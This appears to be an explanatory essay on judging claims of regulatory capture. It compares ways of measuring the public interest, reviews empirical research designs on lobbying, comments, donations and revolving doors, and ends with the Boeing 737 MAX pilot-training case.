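The Minerals Management Service had a mandate both to promote offshore drilling and to make sure it was safe. Shapiro treats this conflict as a subtle form of capture, because strict safety regulation would have slowed the drilling. But Wallach, summarising Carrigan's research, writes that the agency was embracing its mandate when it rushed to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since Carrigan judges whether the agency followed its mandate and Shapiro judges whether the mandate was sound.

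### Net social benefit

Cost-benefit analysis can be used to judge a statute as well as an agency. The analyst estimates a regulation's effects on everyone, puts a money value on each, subtracts the costs from the benefits and compares the result with the alternatives. The formula for weak and strong capture relies on this measure. The analysis requires data on the effects, and money values for things that nobody buys directly, such as a lower risk of death.

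The main advantage of cost-benefit analysis is that other people can check the calculation. Livermore and Revesz, in *The Regulatory Review*, write that it has accepted professional norms and that its focus on all of a regulation's effects helps officials consider a wide range of interests. Livermore (2014), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence*, argues that standard methods also constrain the White House officials who review agencies' work. If so, an official who wanted to favour an industry might have to use an unusual assumption, which outsiders could notice.

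People disagree about the values, however, and the data may come from the industry. Shapiro argues that regulated firms dominate the information that agencies receive. A firm also tends to know better than its regulator what a rule would cost it, and has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

Some effects are hard to estimate until it is too late. According to an essay in ProMarket, economists could properly assess how far regulation had distorted the trucking and airline markets only after the government removed it. An analyst should therefore judge regulators by the estimates they could have made at the time.

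Mark Calabria of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Rooting Out Regulatory Capture* (2016) that cost-benefit analyses should account for the likelihood of capture. This makes sense for a legislature deciding whether to regulate. It would be circular when testing whether a regulator has been captured, because an analyst who had already subtracted an expected loss from capture could not then cite the low net benefit as evidence of capture.

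### The repeated choices of democratic majorities

The public interest can also be defined as what citizens, or their elected representatives, repeatedly choose. Carpenter and Moss trace this idea to James Madison, who wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 of the "permanent and aggregate interests of the community". A single vote after a mining disaster might reflect only a passing mood, so the analyst needs several votes or elections in which the issue was reasonably clear.

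A measure of the public interest can show that voters wanted weak regulation. Carpenter and Moss think that voters have had repeated chances to reject deregulation that comes through elected institutions, so it is less likely to be capture than deregulation that a regulator initiates.

Voters rarely express a view on the details, though. Carpenter and Moss cite a Harris poll in which 73 percent of Americans supported stricter regulation of food safety and 69 percent supported it for banks and financial services. These figures suggest that the public wants stricter regulation, but a regulator can't work out from them how many inspectors to hire.

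Legislatures may also be unrepresentative. Engstrom notes that Iowans tend to end up on agriculture committees. When he wrote, both of Iowa's senators and two of its five representatives sat on one. Political scientists disagree about how much this matters, and Engstrom cites evidence from 1993–1997 that most committee members had preferences close to the median legislator's.

Even a genuine majority may not be a good guide to the public interest. Madison's definition of a faction includes a majority that acts against other citizens' rights or the community's lasting interests. Industries can also try to change what majorities want. Shapiro writes that conservative interests have spent billions of dollars since the 1980s to influence public opinion about government, partly to discredit regulation. If such a campaign succeeds, an analyst who measures the public interest by majority opinion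 will see support for weak rules and find nothing wrong.

### One rule and three verdicts

Suppose a statute requires an agency to limit a solvent in factory air to the lowest level that manufacturers can afford to meet. The agency drafts a limit of 2 parts per million (ppm), the manufacturers lobby against it, and the agency issues a limit of 10 ppm. Its economists value each death prevented at $10 million. The money amounts below are in millions of dollars a year.

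| Limit | Deaths prevented per year | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 ppm (issued) | 40 | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| 5 ppm | 60 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 ppm (drafted) | 70 | 700 | 900 | −200 |

The manufacturers make $6 billion a year in profit, so they could have afforded the 2 ppm limit. Judged by the statute, the whole shift from 2 to 10 ppm was away from the public interest, and it causes 30 more deaths a year.

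The shift improved the rule if we measure the public interest by net benefit. The draft would have cost $200 million a year more than it delivered in benefits, while the final limit has the highest net benefit of the four options. By this measure, the regulator was not captured, regardless of how hard the manufacturers lobbied.

Now suppose three successive legislatures, with elections in between, passed non-binding resolutions in favour of 5 ppm. If we measure the public interest by the choices of majorities, the move from 2 to 5 ppm brought the rule closer to the public interest, and the move from 5 to 10 ppm took it further away. On this measure, only the second step could be capture, and it accounts for 20 of the 30 lives.

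The net benefit comparison also depends on the value assigned to preventing a death. At $15 million, the net benefits of the 10, 5 and 2 ppm limits become 450, 500 and 150. The final limit is still better than the draft, but 5 ppm is best. Above $25 million, even the draft is better than the final limit. At $10 million, 5 ppm would also be best if the manufacturers had persuaded the agency that every cost was twice its true level. The real net benefits would then be 325, 400 and 250.

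Whether the manufacturers gained depends on the baseline. The same was true in Coglianese's example in The Regulatory Review, where an industry cut its costs from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The final limit leaves the manufacturers $750 million a year better off than the draft would have, but $150 million worse off than no rule. The draft is the right baseline for a claim of influence only if the agency would have issued it without the lobbying, which the critic still has to establish.

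If each death is valued at $10 million, the lobbying also fits Coglianese's case of influence that only corrects an excessive rule and so may not harm the public. Reiss (2012) similarly argues that industry can help regulators limit the unintended harm their rules do. But "no harm to the public" here means no net harm. Thirty more workers die each year than would have under the draft, while manufacturers, and perhaps their customers, save money. An analyst who uses net benefit has to justify weighing those deaths against the savings.

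### Wallach's objection to "the" public interest

If reasonable people can choose different measures and reach different verdicts, a claim about "the" public interest may be a political opinion presented as a scientific finding. This is Wallach's main worry. He calls Carpenter and Moss's definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is hard to identify, and he thinks some contributors to their book avoid the difficulty.

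The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee studied rulemaking at the Department of Transportation between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture when an industry was disproportionately involved and consistently influential, at least if its influence seemed to go against what other political actors wanted. Wallach objects that she never explains what public good the department was abandoning. She therefore cannot tell from her data whether businesses captured the department or won their arguments legitimately.

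Wallach also criticises the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's account of the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s. According to Wallach, Cuéllar assumes that the attempt was right and attributes opposition to capture by the tobacco industry. But the opponents included every former chief counsel of the FDA. The statute would apparently have required the agency to take tobacco off the legal market, since nobody could establish that it was safe. Someone could worry about the resulting black market without caring about tobacco companies' profits.

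One reply to Wallach is that analysts should choose a measure and defend it before they examine the evidence. They would then be less tempted to see who won and define the public interest as whatever the winner opposed. People would still disagree about values, but each finding would include the definition it depends on, as in "the agency was captured if the public interest is what the statute requires". Readers who reject that definition would know where they disagree with the analyst.

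The reply only partly succeeds. Few people start investigating an agency without some idea of what it did, so a critic can still choose in advance a measure that is sure to produce a finding of capture. Trying other measures is a better safeguard.

### How to choose a measure

A few rules make the choice easier to defend:

- Match the measure to the accusation. The statute is a natural measure if an agency supposedly ignored it, but not if the industry supposedly wrote it.
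- State which decision the measure recommends, and what evidence would count against the claim, before looking at what the industry wanted.
- Specify the baseline for the public and for the industry.
- Check who supplied the figures, and repeat the calculation with other plausible values.
- Try at least one other measure, and report the result even if it disagrees.

It is a bad sign if a critic changes measures from case to case, for example by citing the statute when it is strict and net benefit when the statute is lax. Senator Mike Lee, writing in the same series as Calabria, accuses members of both parties of condemning capture when that is politically convenient and ignoring it otherwise.

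Unusual inputs are also a reason to suspect a measure. If the agency in the solvent example always valued a prevented death at $10 million, a critic who used $26 million would need to explain why, because that choice alone makes the draft limit look better than the final one. Selective quotation can bias a measure too, as when a critic quotes a statute's safety goal but omits the clause about what manufacturers can afford. The clearest warning sign is a measure that counts any decision the industry likes as a loss to the public, because no evidence could then clear the regulator of capture.

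## Estimating what the regulator would have done without the industry

In the solvent example, the agency drafted a limit of 2 ppm, heard from the manufacturers and issued a limit of 10 ppm. A critic who measures the public interest by the statute can say that the rule got worse, but needs more evidence to blame the manufacturers. The agency's own economists may have objected to the cost, or a new administration may have wanted cheaper rules. If the agency would have raised the limit to 8 ppm without the lobbying, the manufacturers are responsible for only 2 ppm of the increase.

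Researchers can observe an industry's lobbying, but they can't observe how it influenced a decision because they can't rerun the decision without the industry. Instead, they compare the actual decision with a substitute, such as the agency's first draft or the decisions of officials who had less to gain from pleasing the industry. The comparison is more convincing when the two differ in little besides the industry's influence.

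### One correlation, several explanations

Suppose an agency rules on 100 disputes between factories and their neighbours, and sides with the factories in 80. The factories may have captured the agency, but it may also have been following the wishes of voters who wanted jobs, which is representation. Most of the factories' requests may have been good for the public, or the agency may have depended on the factories for technical information.

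Suppose an agency sided with the factories it regulates in 80 disputes, and that we want to know what it would have done if they had never lobbied. If the factories had captured the agency, it might have sided with them in only 50, and the public would have been better off. If the agency was following voters, or if the factories' interests coincided with the public's, the number would have stayed close to 80. If the agency was relying on the factories' information, the number might also have fallen to 50, but many of the 30 changed decisions would have been worse because the agency would have known less. So even an analyst who knew exactly what the agency would have done without the lobbying would need a measure of the public interest to tell capture from useful advice.

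In a case Moss and Carpenter describe, the Federal Radio Commission refused in 1927 to expand the range of frequencies available for broadcasting. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision, so the commission would probably have made it even if established broadcasters had said nothing. Later accounts commonly attributed the refusal to broadcasters who wanted to limit competition, but Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this.

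Moss and Carpenter mention a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees at the Mine Safety and Health Administration measurably affected enforcement, over and above the industry's influence. An analyst who compared enforcement before and after a burst of lobbying could therefore mistake the effect of an election for the effect of the lobbying.

### How an honest regulator can favour established firms

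In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) presented a mathematical model in which large, old firms get better treatment even when every firm has the same political influence and makes equally good products. He later described this counterexample to Stigler in ProMarket.

The model is about an agency that reviews new products, such as medicines, and has to decide when to stop reviewing and approve. Each product has a true danger, µ (mu), which is roughly the number of people it would harm in a given period. The agency cannot observe µ directly. It observes the harm that accumulates in trials, which after a review of length t is:

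X(t) = µt + σz(t)

The second part of the formula is random noise, and a larger σ (sigma) makes the trials harder to interpret. As results come in, the agency updates its estimate of µ and becomes more certain of it, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

Approval gives the agency a political benefit, A, because patients want the product, but it damages the agency's reputation if the product harms people. Carpenter assumes that a recall cannot repair this damage, since it would only confirm that the agency had made a bad decision. If the agency knew µ exactly, it would approve any product for which µ was less than δA, where δ (delta) is the rate at which it discounts the future. Because it has only an estimate, it waits until the estimate is below δA by some margin. This margin reflects the value of learning more before making an irreversible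 decision, and it shrinks as the agency becomes more certain.

Suppose δA is 10, and the agency estimates a danger of 8 for both a new firm's product and an old firm's. If it knows little about the new firm and requires a margin of 3, it keeps reviewing the new firm's product, because 8 is above 7 (10 minus 3). If it knows more about the old firm and requires a margin of only 1, it approves the old firm's product, because 8 is below 9 (10 minus 1).

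The agency knows more about the old firm because a firm's products have something in common, such as the care that goes into making them. Carpenter adds a component of danger that varies between firms with a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of spread, and here also of the agency's uncertainty). In the simplest case, where a firm has M approved products and none under review, the agency's remaining uncertainty about that firm is:

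1 / (1 + M)

This is 1 for a new firm and 0.1 for a firm with nine approved products. If the variance between products is also 1, the agency begins its review with a total variance of 2 for the new firm's product and 1.1 for the old firm's. If σ is 1 with time measured in years, the new firm's product needs about five months of trials before the agency is as certain about it as it was about the old firm's product at the start of its review.

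Carpenter shows that a firm with a slightly worse safety reputation than average can get a faster approval than an unknown firm with identical trial results, because the agency is more familiar with it. This advantage fades in long reviews, as the agency eventually learns more about the product from the trials than from the firm's history.

In the model, the first product for a disease also has an advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment stop pressing the agency for another one. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures half of those who take it. The first drug gives a cure to 50,000 people who had none, the second to 25,000 and the third to 12,500. The agency gains less from each later drug, so it takes longer to approve it. Large firms tend to benefit because they can afford to enter new markets early. A later drug can have the advantage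 if it is much better. If the first drug cures 10 percent of patients and the second cures 90 percent, the second gives a cure to 81,000 people who had none, compared with 10,000 for the first.

Noll warned that a search for the winners from a regulation will always find some, and Carpenter's model explains how those winners can be large, old firms. But the model doesn't show that the FDA works this way, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. Carpenter assumes that products arrive at a constant rate however strict the agency is, whereas real firms choose what to submit. He replies that this choice cannot remove the agency's uncertainty, because if firms submitted only good products, the agency would stop checking carefully and firms would then start submitting bad ones. He also assumes that the agency remembers every earlier review, although officials leave and take their knowledge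 with them.

The model does not rule out capture either. When Carpenter adds political influence for large firms, that influence magnifies the advantage of entering a market early. An agency could be learning about firms and favouring the powerful ones at the same time.

Carpenter suggests controlling for a firm's earlier submissions as one way to tell the explanations apart. If familiarity explains why large firms get faster approvals, this should shrink the effect of firm size. Mary Olson's 1997 study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 found shorter approval times for firms with more applications, but also for firms with more employees and more research. These characteristics go together, so their effects are hard to separate. Earlier submissions are also an ambiguous measure, because a firm that has submitted 50 products has given the agency a lot of data, but its staff have also had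 many chances to befriend the reviewers.

Carpenter's model also allows a sharper test. It predicts that the advantage of being first depends on how well patients organise, whereas under a capture theory it would depend on how well producers do. An analyst could compare diseases with and without active patient groups.

### When the agency needs the industry's information

Carpenter's agency learns from trials, but regulators in the complex fields McCarty describes depend on companies for information. According to Moss and Carpenter, McCarty argues that policy in these fields can seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest. Such policy may still serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

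Suppose a new financial product would leave the public 20 worse off if nobody regulated it, and a ban would leave the public no better or worse off. A regulator who knew everything the banks know could write a rule that left the public 40 better off. The real regulator has to rely on the banks' account of the risks and writes a gentler rule that leaves the public 15 better off. Without that account, the regulator would have had to choose between the ban and no regulation, so the public gained at least 15 from the banks' involvement. Comparing the real rule with the ideal one would suggest a loss of 25, but a regulator who refused to listen to the banks could not have written the ideal rule.

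This is a good reason not to use an all-knowing regulator as the counterfactual. But the argument takes the regulator's ignorance as given, and an industry may have helped cause it. If the banks had lobbied the legislature to cut the regulator's research budget, a fair comparison would include the rule a better-informed regulator would have written. An analyst should therefore ask why the regulator lacks expertise.

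Complexity doesn't always leave a regulator dependent in this way. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as an exception, because the process itself generates information. The FDA can delay a product and ask its maker for more studies, so it doesn't have to take the company's word.

### Comparing comments with final rules

Researchers can use the proposals that American agencies publish for comment as a stand-in for the rules the agencies would have issued if nobody had commented.

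*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also increased with businesses' share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, businesses submitted more than 57 percent of the comments in the study and public interest groups 6 percent.

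These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the comment process gives everyone an equal say, but they are weaker evidence of what the agencies would otherwise have done. An agency that expects to make concessions may propose a stricter rule than it really wants, in which case the change from proposal to final rule exaggerates the influence of the comments. The comparison can also understate companies' influence, because it misses any success they had in persuading officials before the proposal came out.

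Businesses may also submit better comments. A refinery operator can point out that no valve is made in the size a rule requires, and the agency harms no one by correcting the mistake. The comparison cannot distinguish such a correction from a concession without a measure of the public interest. Yackee's later research on the Department of Transportation, which Wallach criticised, has the same limitation.

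Groups also choose when to act. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, suggests that a group's decision to run one may depend on how likely the group thinks it is to succeed. If companies similarly comment mainly on rules that the agency is willing to change, their comments will match the changes even when the comments did not cause them.

Some researchers look for copied text instead of judging whether a rule moved in a group's direction. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) collected all the public comments that a representative sample of American interest groups submitted from 2000 to 2016, and used plagiarism detection software to measure how much of the groups' suggested wording reached the final rules. A long matching passage is good evidence that the wording came from the group. But Dwidar and Thomas note that officials often seek out such language, so the agency may have already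 wanted the policy and borrowed only the group's wording.

Researchers can also narrow the period in which a change occurred, which leaves fewer other events that could explain it. *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, an article by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, reports that Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee used plagiarism software to compare the drafts agencies sent to OIRA for White House review with the rules that came out. The article also cites an earlier finding that rules discussed at meetings with outside parties were 29 percent more likely to change than other rules. That figure probably overstates the meetings' effect, since lobbyists tend to request meetings about controversial rules, which OIRA might have changed anyway.

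### Following donations to nonprofits

A regulator may discount a company's comment because the company has an obvious interest, and give more weight to a charity or research group that agrees with the company. If the company has recently given the charity money, the two comments are less independent than they look.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) investigated this using American rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. It identified 892 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 and had commented on at least one rule. It then matched tax records of donations by the companies' foundations with comments by about 11,000 nonprofits that had received such donations.

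A drug company will naturally give to health charities, and both will tend to comment on health rules. To account for this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years. In a typical year, 0.175 percent of all possible pairs commented on the same rule. A donation in the same year or the year before was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent. The increase was 46 percent when they also controlled for how active each company and nonprofit was in each year. With the same controls, donations made in the year after the comments showed no such association.

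The timing makes it unlikely that the pairs simply had a long-standing interest in the same subjects. According to Bertrand and colleagues, companies may be buying comments, or they may be funding nonprofits that already agree with them on a coming rule and could not otherwise afford to take part.

Donations can mislead a regulator even when they go to nonprofits that already agree with the donor. Suppose ten nonprofits have opinions about a rule, five on each side, but only two from each side can afford to comment. If a company pays for the other three on its side to comment, the regulator receives five comments for the company's position and two against, though nobody has changed their mind. The regulator could allow for this if it knew about the donations, but they are hard to trace.

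The content of the comments provides some evidence that donations do more than help nonprofits take part. After a donation, a nonprofit's comment was more similar to the company's than usual for that pair, by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation in similarity scores. The difference is small, and the estimate is not very precise. The researchers also scored how negative each comment was, in case the nonprofits were using the company's vocabulary to argue against it. They found no sign of this, but also no sign that donations brought the tone of the comments closer together.

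Bertrand and colleagues then compared companies' comments with the discussion of comments that an agency publishes when it issues a final rule. The discussion was more similar to a company's comment, by 16 percent of a standard deviation, if a nonprofit that the company had recently funded had also commented. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change this result. Agencies also cited such companies 33 percent more often, but this result comes only from agencies that regularly name commenters. When the researchers included all agencies, the estimates were much smaller and some were no longer statistically significant.

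Officials may discuss a company's argument at length in order to reject it, so a long discussion doesn't show that the argument changed the rule. Even when the rule does change, the company's argument may not be the reason. Wells Fargo complained that the proposed Volcker Rule, which restricted speculative trading by banks, would require it to analyse its trading transaction by transaction. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a grant from the bank, complained that the rule was too complex. The regulator replaced the wording that had caused the concern about individual transactions, but a number of commenters had raised that concern, so it might have made the change without hearing from the bank or the council.

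A donation is an action by a company, so this research comes closer to the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard than a correlation between an industry's wishes and regulatory outcomes does. The company's reasons for donating are less clear. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that corporate foundations' giving followed similar patterns to companies' political contributions, and estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. If that is right, most corporate giving has other purposes, and an investigator cannot infer a political motive from a donation alone. *Hall of Mirrors* quotes a leaked Monsanto email about keeping the company "in the background", but one company's email is weak evidence of the motives of the other companies in the sample.

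The research may also miss the donations that matter most. The data do not include gifts that companies make directly rather than through a foundation, and a company with something to hide has good reason to give directly.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

The movement of staff between regulators and the firms they deal with is often called the revolving door. The commissioner who left the Federal Communications Commission for Comcast is a suspicious example, but we cannot tell from one career how the official would have voted without the prospect of the job. The United States Patent and Trademark Office provides a better test, because its examiners make a great many similar decisions about whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover.

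*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked these decisions to the examiners' later careers and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The study covered more than 10,000 examiners and more than a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms, according to Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, an article by a law firm. The future employers were therefore firms that represent inventors, rather than the inventors themselves.

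This pattern has several possible innocent explanations. An examiner who specialises in batteries is likely to move to a firm that handles battery patents, and those patents may be unusually good. Tabakovic and Wollmann reduced this problem by controlling for technology class. Firms may also hire examiners who happened to have been generous to them, in which case the prospect of a job did not affect their decisions.

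Other results in the study make these explanations less convincing. Examiners were also lenient toward firms that might have hired them but did not. Those firms cannot have chosen the examiners for past generosity, because they never hired them. *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2017), an earlier version of the study, uses geographic location to infer where an examiner was likely to work. The effect was also strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and weaker in recessions. If examiners and firms merely shared a specialty, there would be no obvious reason for the effect to rise and fall with the job market.

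The study also provides some evidence of harm to the public. The patents examiners granted these firms had broader scope, and later patents cited them less often, which Tabakovic and Wollmann interpret as a sign of lower quality. In an appendix, they estimate that examiners removed 1.42 fewer claims (statements of what a patent covers) from the applications of firms that later hired them. Some of the appendix estimates fall when the researchers limit the influence of extreme values. Citations are also an imperfect measure of the public interest, since a patent in a small field may attract few citations and still protect a real invention.

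This is the strongest evidence of a shift among the studies described here, but it does not show the action and intent that Carpenter and Moss's standard requires. An examiner who hopes for a job might be lenient without any encouragement from the firm, and the firm might hire them only for their knowledge of patent law. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence that firms told examiners leniency would improve their chances of being hired, or deliberately rewarded it.

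The patent study's finding may not apply to other agencies either. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door is more desirable at some agencies than at others. It contrasts the patent study with research on division heads at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where the concern is that regulators may pick up the industry's cultural biases. An official could also try to impress a future employer by being strict, since companies will pay for someone who knows how to find violations. An analyst therefore can't predict from the prospect of a job whether an official will be stricter or more lenient.

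### Rotating and randomly assigning regulators

In all of these studies, companies chose whether to comment, donate or hire. In a stronger design, neither the companies nor the officials make the important choice.

One way to estimate what a regulator would have done without the industry is to rotate inspectors. Suppose state and federal inspectors take turns visiting the same nursing homes, on a schedule that nobody can alter. Federal inspectors fail the homes on 20 percent of visits and state inspectors on 10 percent. Because both groups visit the same homes, differences between the homes cannot explain the gap.

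The gap still doesn't show that the homes have captured the state inspectors. The state may have fewer staff, its legislators may fear that homes will close, or the federal inspectors may be too harsh. An analyst could find out which inspectors were more accurate by comparing their ratings with later injuries to residents. The federal ratings also don't show what the state inspectors would do without any industry influence, because the homes may lobby both groups.

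Random assignment can isolate one source of influence. Suppose a country requires 400 meat plants to hire hygiene auditors, and each plant chooses and pays its own. The government randomly selects 200 of the plants, assigns auditors to them, and pays those auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. A laboratory then tests every plant independently.

| | Plants that auditors passed | Plants that met the standard in laboratory tests |
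|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 90% | 55% |
| Government assigns and pays the auditor | 60% | 55% |

Random assignment should make the two groups of plants similar in every other respect. Letting plants choose and pay their auditors appears to raise the pass rate by 30 percentage points. The laboratory tests show that these extra passes are mistakes, so the assigned auditors were not simply too strict.

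The government changed both who chose the auditor and who paid, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered more. Auditors may also behave differently when they know a laboratory will check their work. And plants may have received false reports without asking for them, because an auditor who wants to be hired again can guess what the plant would like to hear.

Experiments like this are also difficult to apply to the most important claims of capture. A government can assign hundreds of auditors at random, but it can't randomly decide whether the oil industry lobbies against a particular law. For a single major decision, an analyst usually has to combine weaker comparisons with evidence of what companies and officials said and did.

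### What each design can establish

This table's columns correspond to the three parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard. Stronger designs give better evidence that policy shifted, but not necessarily better evidence of what the industry intended.

| Design | Can it measure the public interest? | Can it show a shift? | Can it show industry action and intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between industry wishes and outcomes | No | No, because representation, shared interests and reliance on information fit equally well | No |
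| Comments compared with final rules | Only with a separate measure of harm | Partly, although the agency might have changed the rule anyway | Shows that firms openly asked for a change, but not that they caused it |
| Donations compared with later comments and agency discussions | Only with a separate measure of harm | Shows a change in what agencies discuss, not necessarily in the rules | Shows that firms gave money, but rarely why |
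| Examiners' decisions compared with their later or likely employers | Partly, if citations are a fair measure of patent quality | Yes, with good evidence against several innocent explanations | No, because examiners may be lenient without encouragement |
| Different inspectors rotating through the same firms | Only with later outcomes, such as injuries | Shows that inspectors differ, but not why | No |
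| Random assignment of inspectors or auditors | Yes, if someone independently checks the results | Yes, for the arrangement that the experiment changes | Usually not |

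## Showing that the industry acted and intended the shift

Tabakovic and Wollmann could show that patent examiners favoured likely future employers, but not whether anyone at those firms had encouraged it. To find that out, an investigator has to look at what people in the industry wrote, said and did.

Carpenter and Moss require that the industry, or some part of it, "actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest". They also require that the push plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift, but do not say how large a part. In the solvent example, the limit rose by 8 ppm. If manufacturers caused 2 ppm of that rise, their share would be a quarter, and if they caused 0.5 ppm, it would be a sixteenth. Most people would call a quarter appreciable and might hesitate over a sixteenth, so a critic should state the estimate and let readers judge.

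The word "knowingly" is harder to interpret. An executive who lobbies for lower capital requirements may sincerely believe that banks will lend more and everyone will gain. Taken literally, the word excludes this executive, who did not know that the policy would hurt the public. It also excludes most other lobbyists, since few of them think they are working against the public.

The standard itself is worded more loosely. It requires action and intent "in pursuit of this policy shift", which a company could have even if its executives thought the shift was harmless. On this reading, the investigator has to show that the company sought the change, and judges separately, by the chosen measure of the public interest, whether the change did harm. This is more workable, because it is much easier to find out what policy a company wanted than whether its executives thought the policy was harmless.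 The drawback is that honest lobbying can count toward a finding of capture when the policy turns out to be bad.

On either reading, the intent has to be the industry's, and the regulator's state of mind does not matter. Officials may accept a bribe, give in to a threat of legal or political retaliation, or gradually come to think as the industry does. Carpenter and Moss mean their definition to cover all of these, and note that an agency "may not be fully conscious" of the influence on it. So proving that an official was honest does not rule out capture.

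### Motive, action, intent and effect

People who allege capture often treat evidence of a motive, an action, an intention or an effect as sufficient on its own, even though each can exist without the others.

- **Motive.** A ban on a pesticide would cost its maker $50 million a year. The company has an obvious reason to fight the ban, but its directors think they would lose and do nothing. Carpenter and Moss quote a character in a P. D. James novel: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive."
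- **Action.** The regulator asks a university laboratory for its data on the pesticide, and the laboratory sends accurate results. It has no stake in the ban and no view about it. Its action may change the decision, but it was only answering a question.
- **Intent.** The company's directors resolve to get the ban delayed and set aside money for a campaign. Before the campaign begins, a new government drops the ban for reasons of its own. The minutes prove what the directors wanted, but they had not yet approached anyone.
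- **Effect.** The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported in 1987 that workplace safety and environmental regulation fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states. They called this "predation" and explicitly rejected the idea that it was an innocent by-product. Carpenter and Moss cite the article as an example of a vast inference from a statistical correlation, since the uneven burden does not show who sought it.

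Having the first three together still does not establish the fourth, since the agency may already have decided to do what the company wanted.

### Where the proof comes from

The most useful internal document is one in which someone with authority stated, before the decision, what policy the company wanted and how it would get it. Documents written afterwards are less reliable. A lobbyist who tells a paying client "we killed that rule" has a reason to exaggerate. A rude message from a junior employee may show their opinion of the regulator but little about the company's plans. Leaked documents also tend to be the most embarrassing ones, and a company with careful lawyers may have put nothing in writing.

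Meeting records show who had access to officials. Shapiro describes a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 39 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before the EPA published each proposal, industry had on average 84 informal contacts with the agency, such as meetings, calls and letters, while public interest groups had 0.7. But a log of meetings rarely records what people asked for. Regulators also need to talk to the firms they regulate, so we would expect a long list of meetings from a diligent agency as well as a captured one.

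An official who grants a lobbyist's request may already have agreed with it. Shapiro suggests that companies lobbying the White House reviewers at OIRA may be "preaching to the choir", since the staff are mostly economists who already worry about the cost of regulation. The records would then show a request followed by the desired result, even though the request changed little.

A passage copied from a company's draft into a rule has the same weakness as the copied comments that Dwidar and Thomas studied. The agency may have already chosen the policy and asked the company for help with it, so the investigator needs to check the correspondence around the draft. A lack of copied text proves little, because a company can ask for a change by phone and leave the drafting to the agency.

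Testimony can explain what was said in a meeting, but witnesses have interests and imperfect memories, and they may speak in generalities. At the Senate hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1975, Donald Baker of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division said that regulatory agencies had "generally been influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate". Baker was arguing for a change in the law, and this remark does not identify anything an airline did to obtain a particular decision. A witness who had attended an airline's planning meeting would have been more useful.

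Because each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, a sequence of different kinds is more convincing than several items of the same kind. For example, an investigator might find a company's plan to request an exemption, a record of its meeting with the regulator the following week, and a draft rule from the day after the meeting that adds the exemption. The less likely each item would be if the industry were innocent, the more it should raise the investigator's confidence.

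### Boeing and pilot training for the 737 MAX

Boeing's dealings with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over the 737 MAX left an unusually full record of what a company wanted from its regulator. The FAA certified the MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling jet, and airlines began flying it in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

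In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down and the pilots could not counteract it. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), the failure of a single sensor triggered MCAS each time. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one, contrary to an FAA requirement.

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots of the older 737 needed before they could fly the MAX. Boeing wanted the group to accept a computer-based course, because simulator sessions would cost airlines more and because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training.

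There is also evidence of intent from well before the decision. Minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. Staff planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

In March 2016 Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He said that it operated only far outside normal flight, and the group agreed. Around the same time, Boeing's engineers were expanding MCAS to operate at much lower speeds as well. In August the group provisionally accepted computer-based training.

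Forkner noticed the change in a simulator that November and told a colleague in a chat message that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. If the message is accurate, he gave the group false information in March but did not intend to deceive it, so the case for deception depends mainly on what he did after November. In January 2017 he reminded the group to remove MCAS from its draft report, and in March he wrote in an email that Boeing would not allow a simulator requirement and would confront any regulator who tried to impose one. The group's final report in July required only computer-based training and did not mention MCAS. Forkner's lawyer said the chat messages were about a simulator that was not working properly.

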